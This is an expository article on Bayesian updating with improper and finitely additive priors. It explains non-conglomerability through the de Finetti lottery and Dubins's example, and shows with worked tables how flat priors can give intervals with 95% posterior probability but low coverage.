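# Non-conglomerability and confident error in Bayesian updating with improper or finitely additive priors

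## Additivity, improper priors and two ways to judge an interval

Bayesian statistics describes learning as a change in probabilities. A statistician starts with a prior, which distributes belief over the possible values of an unknown quantity θ (the parameter), and a model, which gives the probability of each possible observation x at each value of θ. Bayes's formula multiplies the two and rescales the product to add up to one. The result is the posterior, the statistician's distribution of belief about θ after seeing x.

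Someone who knows little about θ may want a prior that favours no value over any other. A uniform distribution does this on a finite range, but no ordinary probability distribution is uniform on an infinite one, such as the natural numbers or the whole real line. Two substitutes appear in the literature. An improper prior is a measure with infinite total mass, such as a flat density on the real line. A merely finitely additive probability has total mass one, but its addition rule holds only for finitely many events at a time.

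Much applied work uses improper priors without trouble. But *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) recounts problems, found by the statistician Mervyn Stone in the 1970s, in which they fail badly. In these problems, a hypothesis about θ and the data has a high posterior probability whatever data are observed, yet for every fixed value of θ it is rarely true of the data sampled. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti had already found a related oddity. Merely finitely additive probabilities can fail to be conglomerable, which means that an event's probability can lie outside the range of its probabilities given each possible observation.

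### A lottery with one ticket for each natural number

The de Finetti lottery, as Bartha calls it, has infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each ticket has the same chance, ε, of winning.

Finite additivity is the rule that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events (events no two of which can happen together) is the sum of their probabilities. Under this rule ε must be zero, because if it were positive, some finite number of tickets would together have a probability above one. If ε were one in a million, for example, 1,000,001 tickets would be enough. Countable additivity extends the rule to a countably infinite list of disjoint events, and it contradicts the set-up. Some ticket is certain to win, so the union of all the tickets has probability one, but their separate probabilities add up to 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.

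Kolmogorov's standard axioms of probability include countable additivity, which rules out the lottery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*, de Finetti kept the lottery and required only finite additivity. Philosophers still dispute whether countable additivity is the right axiom to give up.

Under such a probability, every finite set of tickets has probability zero, and every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability one. For other sets, such as the even numbers, Schirokauer and Kadane's *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* compares three definitions of "uniform". The strictest gives a set its limiting relative frequency, which is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n numbers that belong to the set, wherever that limit exists. A looser one requires only that a set keep its probability when every member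 is shifted by one. The loosest requires only that, for each m, the set of numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by m has probability 1/m. All three give the even numbers probability one half.

None of them determines the probability of every set. Schirokauer and Kadane build a set from blocks of doubling length. It contains the first half of the numbers from 5 to 8 but not the second half, and the same pattern repeats for 9 to 16, 17 to 32 and so on. As n grows, the share of the first n numbers that fall in this set keeps moving between one half and two thirds, so it has no limit. Even uniform distributions of the strictest kind can give the set any probability from zero to one.

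These distributions exist, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, shows that every proof needs some form of this axiom, so nobody can construct a merely finitely additive probability that gives each individual number probability zero. He therefore questions the practical relevance of such probabilities.

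### Improper priors and formal posteriors

An improper prior instead handles the same difficulty by keeping countable additivity and dropping the requirement that the total be one. For the lottery, the flat improper prior assigns weight 1 to each ticket, so seven tickets have weight 7 and all the tickets together have infinite weight. On the real line, a flat density gives each interval a weight equal to its length. A proper prior is countably additive and has total mass one.

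To update on an improper prior π, the statistician puts it into Bayes's formula as if it were a probability:

π(θ | x) = p(x | θ) π(θ) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The result is the formal posterior. If p(x) is finite, it adds up to one and looks like any other posterior. Doubling the prior everywhere doesn't change the posterior because the factor cancels, so only the prior's relative weights matter.

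The integral is not always finite. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) study a particle counter that registers signal events at an unknown rate s and background events at a known rate. With a prior proportional to 1/s, the integral diverges near s = 0 and there is no proper posterior. With a flat prior on s, the integral is finite and the posterior is proper. Even then, p(x) is not a probability distribution for the data, because the prior's infinite mass makes the total mass of p(x) infinite too.

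The flat improper prior and the finitely additive uniform distribution are different objects, though they can look like two notations for one state of belief. If the organisers announce that the winning ticket is 1, 2 or 3, the improper prior gives each ticket a weight of 1, so each gets probability one third. The finitely additive distribution gives all three tickets probability zero, so the usual ratio for conditional probability is 0/0, and an agent with this distribution has to specify the conditional probabilities separately.

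Improper and finitely additive priors can both be obtained as limits of proper priors. This is a common argument for linking them, but it establishes little, as Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019) show in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*. Suppose tickets numbered 0 to n have equal chances, and n grows. After rescaling, the limit inside any bounded stretch is the flat improper prior. Without rescaling, every ticket's chance goes to zero and the limits are finitely additive uniform distributions. A small change to the sequence can alter the first limit without altering the others. At each n, the combined chance of the tickets up to √n is redistributed among them in proportion to 2^k, where k is the ticket's number. At n = 10,000 this affects tickets 0 to 100, whose combined chance is about 1%. That share shrinks to zero as n grows,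 so the finitely additive limits stay the same, but the improper limit is now proportional to 2^k instead of flat.

The same construction works for any improper prior. An improper limit preserves the relative probabilities within bounded regions, while a finitely additive limit describes where most of the probability goes as it moves off to infinity.

### Posterior probability and coverage

Suppose a statistician observes x and reports an interval for θ. We can judge the interval by its posterior probability or by its coverage. The posterior probability is the probability, given the observed x, that the uncertain θ lies in this fixed interval. Coverage is the probability, for a fixed true value of θ, that an interval computed from varying data contains that value. Heinrich and colleagues stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of the particular interval that one measurement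 produces, and that it can depend on the true value, which the experimenter does not know.

In the best-known example, the interval's posterior probability and its coverage are equal. Suppose X is normal with mean θ and variance 1, the prior on θ is flat on the real line, and the reported interval is x ± 1.96. The density of x given θ is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2). Multiplying by a constant prior does not change this, so the formal posterior for θ is normal with mean x and variance 1, and the interval has posterior probability 95% for every x. For any fixed θ, the interval contains θ exactly when X lies within 1.96 of θ, so its coverage is also 95%. The two match because, as *Interval estimations in metrology* (2014) explains, the density is unchanged when x and θ are swapped.

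A proper prior breaks this match. Replace the flat prior by a normal one with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior then has mean x/2 and variance 1/2, and the interval with 95% posterior probability is x/2 ± 1.386. It contains θ exactly when X lies within 2.772 of 2θ. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the coverage at θ is

C(θ) = Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772),

a special case of the formula in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018). Both intervals have posterior probability 95% for every x, under their own priors, but their coverage differs:

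| True θ | Coverage, flat prior | Coverage, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 95% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 95% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 95% | 11.0% |

Judged on coverage alone, the flat prior looks safer than the normal prior. The normal prior pulls every estimate towards zero, which improves coverage when θ is near zero and reduces it when θ is far away. But it gives values as far out as 3 or 4 very little probability, and when coverage is averaged over the normal prior, the shortfalls far from zero exactly balance the gains near it.

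### The averaging identity

We can check the balance in this example. If we draw θ from the prior and then X from the model, X = θ + Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of θ. The interval contains θ when X − 2θ = Z − θ lies between −2.772 and 2.772. Since Z − θ is the difference of two independent standard normals, its variance is 2. The bound 2.772 is 1.96 times √2, so the interval contains θ with probability 95%.

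The general argument takes a few lines. Let A be any statement about the data and the parameter together, such as "the interval computed from x contains θ". Write P(A | θ) for its sampling probability, which in this instance is the coverage, and π(A | x) for its posterior probability. Bayes's formula gives the joint density of x and θ in two forms:

p(x | θ) π(θ) = π(θ | x) p(x).

Now integrate over all the pairs (x, θ) for which A is true. Integrating the left-hand form over x first and θ second gives the average of P(A | θ) over the prior. Integrating the right-hand form over θ first and x second gives the average of π(A | x) over the data. Under a proper prior both averages are the probability of A, so

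∫ P(A | θ) π(θ) dθ = ∫ π(A | x) p(x) dx.

Harris and Breheny (2025) prove in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* that if an interval has 95% posterior probability for every x, its coverage averaged over the prior is also 95%.

This guarantees little at any single value of θ. With a proper prior on θ ≥ 0, such as one with density exp(−θ), a 95% interval that cuts 2.5% of the posterior from each end has a lower limit above zero for every x. If θ is zero, the interval never contains it, so its coverage is zero even though its posterior probability is 95%. The identity permits this because a single point or a small region contributes little to the average.

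Under a proper prior, the identity does rule out a posterior probability that exceeds the sampling probability by at least a fixed gap for every x and θ. Suppose A had posterior probability of at least 90% for every x and sampling probability of at most 50% for every θ. The right-hand average would be at least 90% and the left-hand average at most 50%, although the two are equal. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié use this argument to show that such a gap, which they call strong inconsistency, can occur only under an improper prior.

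With an improper prior, the two integrals are typically equal only in the sense that both are infinite, which puts no limit on how far apart the posterior and sampling probabilities can be. With a merely finitely additive prior, the total mass is one and both averages are finite, but they can differ because the order of integration matters. The lecture notes *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* describe this as a failure of "integrating out". Each paradox below is a failure of the averaging identity.

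The failure need not do harm, since the intervals may err only on the side of caution. In the counting problem of Heinrich and colleagues, with no background and a flat prior on s, the 90% upper limit for s is 2.30 after a count of zero and 3.89 after a count of one. Coverage is 100% for true rates below 2.30, since even a count of zero gives a limit above the truth. It falls to 90% just past 2.30, climbs to 98% as s approaches 3.89, falls to 90% again, and continues in this way without ever going below 90%. A proper prior that gave weight to all rates could not produce this pattern, because the average coverage would then be above 90%, which would contradict the identity.

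Heinrich and colleagues extend the identity to the flat prior by averaging the coverage over rates from 0 to some maximum and letting the maximum grow. The average does tend to 90%, but their proof has a gap, because it applies the identity to each truncated prior while the limits 2.30 and 3.89 come from the untruncated one. The gap does not matter in this problem or in the normal one, because truncation noticeably alters the posterior only when x falls near the edge of the range. If θ is uniform between −100 and 100 and X has variance 1, values of θ within 3 units of an edge make up 3% of the range. Between −1,000 and 1,000 they make up 0.3%. In some models the region near the edge remains a fixed share of the range however far the range extends, and the difference between the truncated and untruncated posteriors may not shrink.

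## How every possible observation can push a probability the same way

The averaging identity has a simpler version for a single event E. Take a list of possible observations, exactly one of which will occur. Such a list is a partition, and each observation on it is a cell. If there are finitely many cells h₁, …, hₙ, finite additivity alone gives

P(E) = P(E | h₁) P(h₁) + … + P(E | hₙ) P(hₙ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so P(E) lies between the smallest and the largest of the conditional probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 70% chance of a disease if a test comes back positive and a 5% chance if it comes back negative. The doctor's probability before the test has to be between 5% and 70%. A probability of 80% would be an error, because either result would lower it.

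With infinitely many cells, this reasoning can break down. A probability P is conglomerable in a partition if every event E satisfies

inf P(E | h) ≤ P(E) ≤ sup P(E | h),

where the infimum (greatest lower bound) and the supremum (least upper bound) run over all the cells h. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) credits de Finetti with discovering, in a paper of 1930, that finitely additive probabilities can violate this inequality. When they do, P(E) lies a fixed distance above or below every P(E | h), so every possible observation moves the probability of E in the same direction by at least that distance. A countably additive probability never does this in a countable partition, because the formula above then extends to an infinite sum whose weights add up to one.

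### Dubins's example

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *On the Equivalence of Conglomerability and Disintegrability for Unbounded Random Variables*, illustrate the failure with an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins. In one version, someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to pick a whole number X. If it lands heads (event E), she tosses a second fair coin until it first lands heads, and X is the number of tosses. X has a geometric distribution in this case, with probability 2^−i for X = i. If the first coin lands tails, she draws X from the de Finetti lottery, which gives each number probability zero. An observer learns X but does not see the first coin.

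| Value of X | P(heads and this X) | P(tails and this X) | P(heads given this X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 0 | 1 |

The same thing happens at every i, since

P(E | X = i) = (½ · 2^−i) / (½ · 2^−i + ½ · 0) = 1.

The observer starts with a probability of one half for heads and becomes certain of heads whatever X turns out to be. The coin lands tails half the time, and the observer is then certain of something false. More evidence will not correct the error, because conditioning never lowers a probability of one. The observer can predict this before learning X, and so may have reason to avoid learning it.

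Each X = i has positive probability, 2^−(i+1), so the ordinary ratio determines every conditional probability given X = i. These would have to be specified separately only if the events had probability zero, so the result does not depend on any choice by the observer.

The finite formula fails here because its weights, the probabilities of X = 1, X = 2 and so on, add up to only 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The other half belongs to draws that follow tails, where each individual ticket has probability zero. If we apply the formula to tails, each term is 0 × P(X = i), so the sum is zero, although the probability of tails is one half.

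### The same example with finitely many tickets

Suppose the lottery has only 1,000 tickets, each with probability 1/1,000. Everything is now countably additive, and for i up to 1,000

P(E | X = i) = 2^−i / (2^−i + 1/1,000).

At X = 1 the posterior probability of heads is 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998. It falls to 0.969 at X = 5, 0.661 at X = 9 and 0.494, just below one half, at X = 10. By X = 20 it is about 0.001. So low numbers are strong evidence for heads, and nearly all the others up to 1,000 are strong evidence for tails.

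After tails, only tickets 1 to 9 raise the probability of heads above one half, and the chance of drawing one of them is 0.9%. The observer's final probability of heads, averaged over the possible values of X, is about 0.9% when the coin has landed tails and 99.1% when it has landed heads. The mean of the two is 50%, which matches the observer's starting probability, as it should.

Larger lotteries make each low ticket more misleading, and make it rarer for tails to produce one:

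| Tickets in the lottery | P(heads given X = 1) | P(heads given X = 20) | Tickets that favour heads | Chance of one of these after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 1 to 9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 0.488 | 1 to 19 | 0.0019% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999998 | 0.999 | 1 to 29 | 0.0000029% |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 1 | all | 100% |

With N tickets, those numbered below about log₂ N favour heads and those above it favour tails. This boundary rises with N, so any particular ticket eventually favours heads. But in a large finite lottery, a draw that follows tails almost always lands above the boundary and correctly favours tails. In the infinite lottery there is no boundary and every ticket favours heads, so a draw that follows tails is always misleading. This is why the last column falls towards zero as N grows, then jumps to 100% for the infinite lottery.

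The X = 20 column also matters when the infinite lottery is used to approximate a very large finite one. For X = 20, the approximation is good with a billion tickets and very bad with a thousand. No finite number of tickets makes it good for all values of X at once.

### Changing the partition

In Dubins's example, the probabilities of heads and tails are given, and the observation raises the probability of heads. In other examples, the probability of a single event can rise or fall depending on what the observer learns.

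An example usually credited to the French mathematician Paul Lévy uses pairs of positive whole numbers (i, j). Each pair has probability zero, both unconditionally and given any infinite set of pairs. Let A be the event that j is larger than i. If an observer learns that i = 50, only the 50 pairs with j from 1 to 50 fall outside A. Together they have conditional probability zero, so A has conditional probability one. The same holds for every value of i. But if the observer learns j instead, only finitely many values of i are smaller than j, so A has conditional probability zero whatever the value of j.

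No choice of P(A) avoids the problem, since conglomerability in one partition requires P(A) = 1 and in the other P(A) = 0. If two observers start with the same beliefs and one learns i while the other learns j, one becomes certain that A is true and the other that it is false. As with the averaging identity, the order of integration matters, since averaging over j first gives one and averaging over i first gives zero. Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017), in *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*, use a version where each value of i and each value of j has positive probability, so the ratio formula again determines the conditional probabilities.

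The lottery alone can produce a failure of conglomerability. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* describes an event of probability 1/2 that has conditional probability h/(h + k) in every cell of a partition, where h and k are whole numbers that need not be equal. In the lottery, the event could be that the winning number is even, with the tickets sorted into cells of one even and three odd numbers: {2, 1, 3, 5}, {4, 7, 9, 11}, and so on. Every ticket belongs to a cell because there are infinitely many even and odd numbers. If the organisers announce only which cell contains the winning ticket, and the observer considers its four tickets equally likely, the probability of an even number falls from 1/2 to 1/4 whichever cell they announce. With three even numbers and one odd number in each cell, it would rise to 3/4.

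In a finite lottery, the sorting would run out of odd numbers. With 1,000 tickets, the 500 odd numbers fill 166 cells, with two left over, and more than 300 even numbers have no cell. In the infinite lottery, the odd numbers never run out, so every even number gets a cell.

### Conglomerability and averaging

Conglomerability requires only that a probability lie within a range. The finite formula gives more than this, because it makes the probability equal to a particular average. The corresponding property for infinite partitions is disintegrability. P is disintegrable in a partition if

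P(E) = ∫ P(E | h) dP(h)

for every event E, and likewise for the expected value of every bounded random variable, meaning any quantity that depends on the outcome and stays between fixed limits. When P is merely finitely additive, the integral is a limit of finite weighted sums. The weights are the probabilities of groups of cells, so probability that belongs to no single cell still counts. In Dubins's example P(E | X = i) is always one, so its average is one, and P(E) is one half.

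An average always lies within the range of what it averages, so disintegrability implies conglomerability. Dubins (1975) proved the converse in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, if conglomerability covers all bounded random variables and not only events. Under this condition, a bounded random variable cannot have a negative expectation if its conditional expectation is nonnegative in every cell.

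Berti and colleagues give a short proof that conglomerability makes each overall expectation an average of the conditional ones. A bounded random variable's gap in a cell is its conditional expectation there minus its overall expectation. Conglomerability implies that no random variable has a gap that is below zero by at least a fixed amount in every cell. Sums and constant multiples of gaps are gaps of other random variables, so the same is true of every finite combination. If each gap is the payoff of a bet with a price of zero, then no finite combination of these bets is certain to lose at least a fixed amount. By de Finetti's theory of coherent prices, the prices are expected values under some finitely additive distribution over the cells. Every gap averages zero under this distribution, so each overall expectation is the average of the conditional ones.

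The proof needs random variables, since events alone are not closed under addition and multiplication by constants. Berti and colleagues also report a counterexample for events. It pairs off the whole numbers as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and divides the pairs into two infinite groups. Given any single pair, the even number has probability 1/3. The groups as wholes are different:

| | Odd number | Even number | Total | Share of even numbers |
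|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of pairs | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second group of pairs | 5/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/8 |
| All pairs | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Part of the probability in each group belongs to no single number, and that part divides between odd and even in a different ratio from the rest. The distortions cancel over all pairs, and Berti and colleagues prove that every event passes the conglomerability test. But averaging the conditional probabilities can still give the wrong answer. The event "even, and in the first group" has conditional probability 1/3 in the first group's pairs and zero in the others, so its average is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but its actual probability is 1/12.

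The fault shows up in a bet that pays 2 for an even number in the first group, loses 1 for an odd number in the first group, and pays nothing for any number in the second group. The bet's expected value is zero given any pair, but beforehand it is 2 × 1/12 − 1/4 = −1/12. Someone with these probabilities would refuse the bet now but consider it fair after learning the pair, whichever pair it is.

The equivalence can fail when unbounded random variables are included. Schervish and colleagues extend it to the collection of all random variables with finite expectations and conditional expectations, provided the collection meets a further condition. They also give a smaller collection for which the equivalence fails, although it contains every bounded variable.

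A failure can also depend on a very small amount of probability. In a variant of Dubins's example, the person who tosses the second coin stops after 20 tosses and reports X = 1 if no heads has appeared. This changes the probability of any event by less than one in two million. But tickets above 20 now have probability zero after heads as well as after tails, so the observer may set the conditional probability of heads to zero for those tickets. It remains one for X up to 20. Since X is at most 20 with probability one half, the conditional probabilities average to one half, as they should. The error in the original example therefore came entirely from the tiny probabilities that the geometric distribution gives to high numbers. Such a repair is not always possible. Dubins showed that for some partitions there are finitely additive probabilities that no disintegrable probability can approximate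 in this sense.

### How large the failure can be

The repaired version is still merely finitely additive, and conglomerability fails for it in other partitions. *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) proved that every merely finitely additive probability fails conglomerability in some partition, and worked out how large the failure can be.

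They start from a theorem of Yosida and Hewitt, which splits any finitely additive probability into two parts:

P = αP_C + βP_D, with α + β = 1.

P_C is countably additive, and P_D is purely finitely additive, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a countable partition whose cells' P_D-probabilities add up to less than ε. The weights α and β are unique. The de Finetti lottery has β = 1 because the probabilities of its individual tickets add up to zero. In Dubins's example, β = 1/2 because the geometric half is countably additive and the lottery half is purely finitely additive.

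Schervish and colleagues show that β is an upper bound on the failure in any countable partition. Suppose that P(E) exceeds every P(E | hᵢ) by more than b. Then:

1. P(E and hᵢ) is at most (P(E) − b) P(hᵢ) for each i. The P(hᵢ) add up to at most one, so the P(E and hᵢ) add up to at most P(E) − b.
2. The events "not E", "E and h₁", "E and h₂" and so on also form a countable partition. Their probabilities add up to at most 1 − P(E) + P(E) − b = 1 − b.
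3. Only the purely finitely additive part can go missing when we add up the cells of a countable partition, so the same sum is at least 1 − β.

So b is at most β. The same argument applied to "not E" shows that the bound also holds when every observation raises the probability of E. In Dubins's example, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 1 and β is 1/2, so the increase equals the bound.

The bound is also sharp in general, meaning that failures can come as close to β as we like. To see how in the lottery, let E be the event that the winning number is not a multiple of 100, which has probability 99%. Suppose we sort the tickets into cells, each with 99 multiples of 100 and one other number. The first cell contains 100, 200, …, 9,900 and ticket 1, and the second contains 10,000, 10,100, …, 19,800 and ticket 2. If the observer considers the 100 tickets in a cell equally likely, then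 learning which cell contains the winning ticket lowers the probability of E from 99% to 1%, whichever cell it is. With a million in place of a hundred, the probability would fall from 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

The general proof builds its cells in much the same way. Schervish and colleagues choose an event E that carries nearly all of the purely finitely additive part, then cut it into countably many pieces whose individual probabilities add up to very little. They form each cell by joining one of these pieces to a set outside E that has positive probability and is far more probable than the piece.

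This argument requires that P take infinitely many values and that its events form a σ-field, a collection closed under complements and countable unions. The case where P takes only finitely many values requires instead that P be defined on every subset of the space and that its conditional probabilities obey the product rule even given events of probability zero. Neither assumption limits the result much, because every finitely additive probability on a smaller collection of events can be extended to all subsets.

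It follows that a probability is conglomerable in every countable partition exactly when it is countably additive. But when countable additivity fails, the theorem guarantees only that conglomerability fails in some partition, which may be one that no one would be likely to meet in practice, such as the partition into cells of 99 multiples of 100 and one other number. Schervish and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of partitions there is a purely finitely additive probability that is conglomerable in all of them. Someone who knows in advance which few experiments are possible might therefore hold such a probability without ever encountering a failure of conglomerability. This guarantee does not extend to an open-ended list of experiments.

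We also can't always tell which part of a belief causes the failure. Schervish and colleagues trace Dubins's example to a 1972 book by de Finetti, and use it to show that a mixture of two conglomerable probabilities can fail to be conglomerable. Someone certain of heads stays certain whatever X is, and so can someone certain of tails, who gives each X = i probability zero and can therefore choose the conditional probabilities freely. The failure appears only when a person gives some probability to both heads and tails. Mixing can also remove a failure. Suppose a second version of the example has the geometric distribution after tails and the lottery after heads, and we mix the two versions with equal weight. X then has the same distribution after heads as after tails, so it carries no information about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at one half.

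### Partitions with uncountably many cells

Countable additivity prevents failures of conglomerability in countable partitions, but not obviously in larger ones. The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is countably additive, yet each point has probability zero and all the points together have probability one. The addition rule therefore fails for uncountably many events, as it did for the countably many lottery tickets.

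*Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) extends the 1984 theorem to such cases. Let κ be an uncountable cardinal, which is a size of infinite set larger than that of the whole numbers. A probability is κ-additive if, whenever at most κ events form an increasing chain, the probability of their union is the supremum of their probabilities. The theorem is that every probability that is not κ-additive has conditional probabilities that fail to be conglomerable in some partition with at most κ cells. It assumes that there are enough measurable events for the construction, and that κ is not weakly inaccessible. (Weakly inaccessible cardinals are so large that standard set theory cannot prove that they exist.)

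The theorem also depends on de Finetti and Dubins's account of conditional probability, in which a conditional probability is an ordinary probability given a particular event, even one of probability zero. Kolmogorov's theory instead defines conditional probabilities relative to a whole family of events, by requiring that they average back to the unconditional probability, so disintegrability holds by definition.

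This approach leads to the Borel paradox, in which the probability given an event depends on how we describe the event. Suppose a point is uniformly distributed on a sphere, and we learn that it lies on a certain great circle through the poles. If we treat the circle as one of the family of pairs of opposite meridians, the point has probability 1/2 of being within 30 degrees of the equator. If we tilt our coordinates so that the same circle becomes an equator, one of a family of parallel circles, the probability of being within 30 degrees of the original equator is 1/3. A supporter of the de Finetti–Dubins account can say that learning a fact should have one result, however we describe the fact. But then conglomerability can fail even for the uniform distribution on an interval, which complicates any attempt to justify countable additivity by appeal to conglomerability.

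In statistics, the partition of most interest is the one formed by the possible data. Schervish and colleagues treat a flat improper prior on the real line as corresponding to a merely finitely additive prior that gives every unit interval probability zero. The formal posterior for the parameter θ may be countably additive and look entirely normal for every observation x, while the joint distribution of θ and x is not disintegrable in the data partition. An interval computed from x can then have a 95% posterior probability of containing θ for every possible x, without having a 95% probability of containing it before the data arrive.

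## Intervals with high posterior probability and low coverage

Non-conglomerability is defined by comparing posterior probabilities with a prior probability. With an improper prior, this comparison often can't be made, because a statement and its negation can both have infinite weight. Posterior probabilities can instead be compared with sampling probabilities. As before, A is a statement about the data and the parameter together, with posterior probability π(A | x) and sampling probability P(A | θ).

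Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié define two degrees of disagreement between them. A prior leads to strong inconsistency if some statement A satisfies

inf π(A | x) > sup P(A | θ),

where the infimum runs over all possible data and the supremum over all parameter values. It leads to weak inconsistency if some A satisfies

π(A | x) > P(A | θ) for every x and every θ.

Strong inconsistency requires a fixed gap between the posterior and sampling probabilities, while weak inconsistency allows the gap to close in the limit. For example, the posterior probabilities might fall towards 50% as the data become more extreme, and the sampling probabilities might rise towards 50% as θ becomes more extreme.

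Under a proper prior, the averaging identity rules out both strong and weak inconsistency. If every posterior probability of A exceeds every sampling probability, then there is a level c such that the posterior probabilities are all at least c and the sampling probabilities are all at most c. Their averages are equal, so both averages must be c. The posterior and sampling probabilities must then all equal c, except on a set of probability zero, which contradicts the assumption that the posterior probabilities are larger.

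### A prior that rises exponentially

A standard example, which Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié credit to Stone and Dawid (1972), has one observation X, normal with mean θ and variance 1, and a prior proportional to exp(aθ) for some constant a. Multiplying the prior by the density of x gives

π(θ | x) ∝ exp(−(x − θ)²/2 + aθ) ∝ exp(−(θ − x − a)²/2).

The formal posterior is therefore normal with mean x + a and variance 1, and the central interval with 95% posterior probability is x + a ± 1.96. Write X = θ + Z, where Z is standard normal. The interval contains θ exactly when Z + a lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so its coverage is

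Φ(1.96 − a) − Φ(−1.96 − a).

For every θ, the coverage is 48% at a = 2 and 2.1% at a = 4, while the posterior probability is 95% for every x.

With a = 2, the prior gives each value of θ about 7.4 times the weight of the value one unit below it, so it shifts the posterior up by two units whatever the value of x. A proper prior can rise like this over a long stretch, but it must eventually fall, and where it falls it shifts the posterior down.

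Any a other than zero produces strong inconsistency, but a small a has little effect on coverage. For positive a, the statement that θ is greater than x + a/2 has posterior probability Φ(a/2) for every x and sampling probability Φ(−a/2) for every θ. At a = 2 these are 84% and 16%. At a = 0.1 they are 52% and 48%, and the 95% interval still has coverage of 94.9%. A proof that a prior is strongly inconsistent therefore does not show that its intervals are useless, because the gap between the two probabilities may be small.

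The same prior gives poor estimates. The posterior mean, x + a, has an average squared error of 1 + a² at every θ, compared with 1 for x itself. This makes x + a inadmissible, meaning that another estimator does at least as well for every θ and better for some. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié warn against blaming inadmissibility on the infinite mass of the prior. They multiply the prior by exp(−θ²/2), which makes it proper, and multiply the squared error by exp(θ²/2), which penalises errors more when θ is large. The two factors cancel, so the best estimate under the proper prior and the new penalty is still x + a. But when a = 2, the interval x + a ± 1.96 has a coverage of 48% for every θ, so no proper prior can give it a posterior probability of 95% for every x.

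### How the exponential prior arises unnoticed

A flat prior on another scale can lead to the prior exp(2θ), which few people would choose to express ignorance. Suppose a measurement Y of a positive quantity m has multiplicative noise, so that log Y is normal with mean log m and standard deviation s. The median of Y is then m. A statistician who knows only that m is positive might give m a flat prior.

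The flat prior on m is far from flat in log m. It gives weight 9 to the range from 1 to 10 and weight 90 to the range from 10 to 100, although both ranges have the same length in log m. The density of log m is proportional to m = exp(log m). Dividing the logarithms by s, so that the noise has standard deviation 1, turns the problem into the previous one with θ = (log m)/s and a = s. The flat prior on m therefore shifts the interval for log m upwards by s standard deviations.

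| Log standard deviation s | 95% of measurements are within a factor of | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 48.4% |
| 4 | 2,540 | 2.1% |

The choice of scale hardly matters for an instrument accurate to about 20%, but it matters a great deal for a rough estimate that may be out by a factor of 50. If s = 2 and the measurement is 10, the posterior median for m is 546, and the 95% interval runs from 10.8 to about 27,500. The whole interval lies above the measured value, so it excludes m whenever the measurement is too high, which happens half the time.

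More data reduce the error. The average of n independent values of log Y has standard deviation s/√n, so the shift is s/√n standard deviations. With s = 2, sixteen measurements raise the coverage to 92%. A flat prior on log m, which is a prior on m proportional to 1/m, gives a = 0 and coverage of 95% for any number of measurements.

### A flat prior on an unknown sensitivity

In the lognormal case, the flat prior was on the quantity of interest. An improper prior on a nuisance parameter, one that is in the model but not of interest, can do more harm because it can override a sound proper prior on another quantity. *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* gives an example with two Poisson counts.

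Suppose a radioactive source has unknown strength θ. A standard counter registers X events, where X has a Poisson distribution with mean θ. A second counter has unknown sensitivity λ relative to the first and registers Y events, with mean λθ. The statistician has good information about sources of this type and gives θ a gamma(2,1) distribution. The gamma(k,1) distribution has density proportional to θ^(k−1) exp(−θ) and mean k. She knows nothing about λ and gives it a flat prior on the positive numbers. She sees Y but not X.

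One count from a counter of unknown sensitivity ought to leave her opinion of θ alone, since any count fits a strong source with an insensitive counter as well as it fits a weak source with a sensitive one. To obtain the formal posterior, she averages the probability of y over λ for each value of θ:

∫ exp(−λθ) (λθ)^y / y! dλ = 1/θ.

The result is the same for every y. Multiplying it by the prior density θ exp(−θ) gives exp(−θ), which is the gamma(1,1) distribution. Her beliefs change in the same way whatever she sees:

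| | Before the count | After any count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | 2 | 1 |
| Probability that θ is below 1 | 26% | 63% |
| Probability that X = 2 | 18.75% | 12.5% |

The last row is for a second observable, the count on the standard counter, so the error affects checkable predictions as well as parameters.

Other priors for θ make the change far larger. A gamma(k,1) prior becomes a gamma(k−1,1) posterior. With k = 1.05, the probability that θ lies between 0 and 0.1 is about 8% under the prior and about 91% after any count. As k falls towards 1, the posterior concentrates closer to zero, and at k = 1 the integral diverges, so no proper posterior exists.

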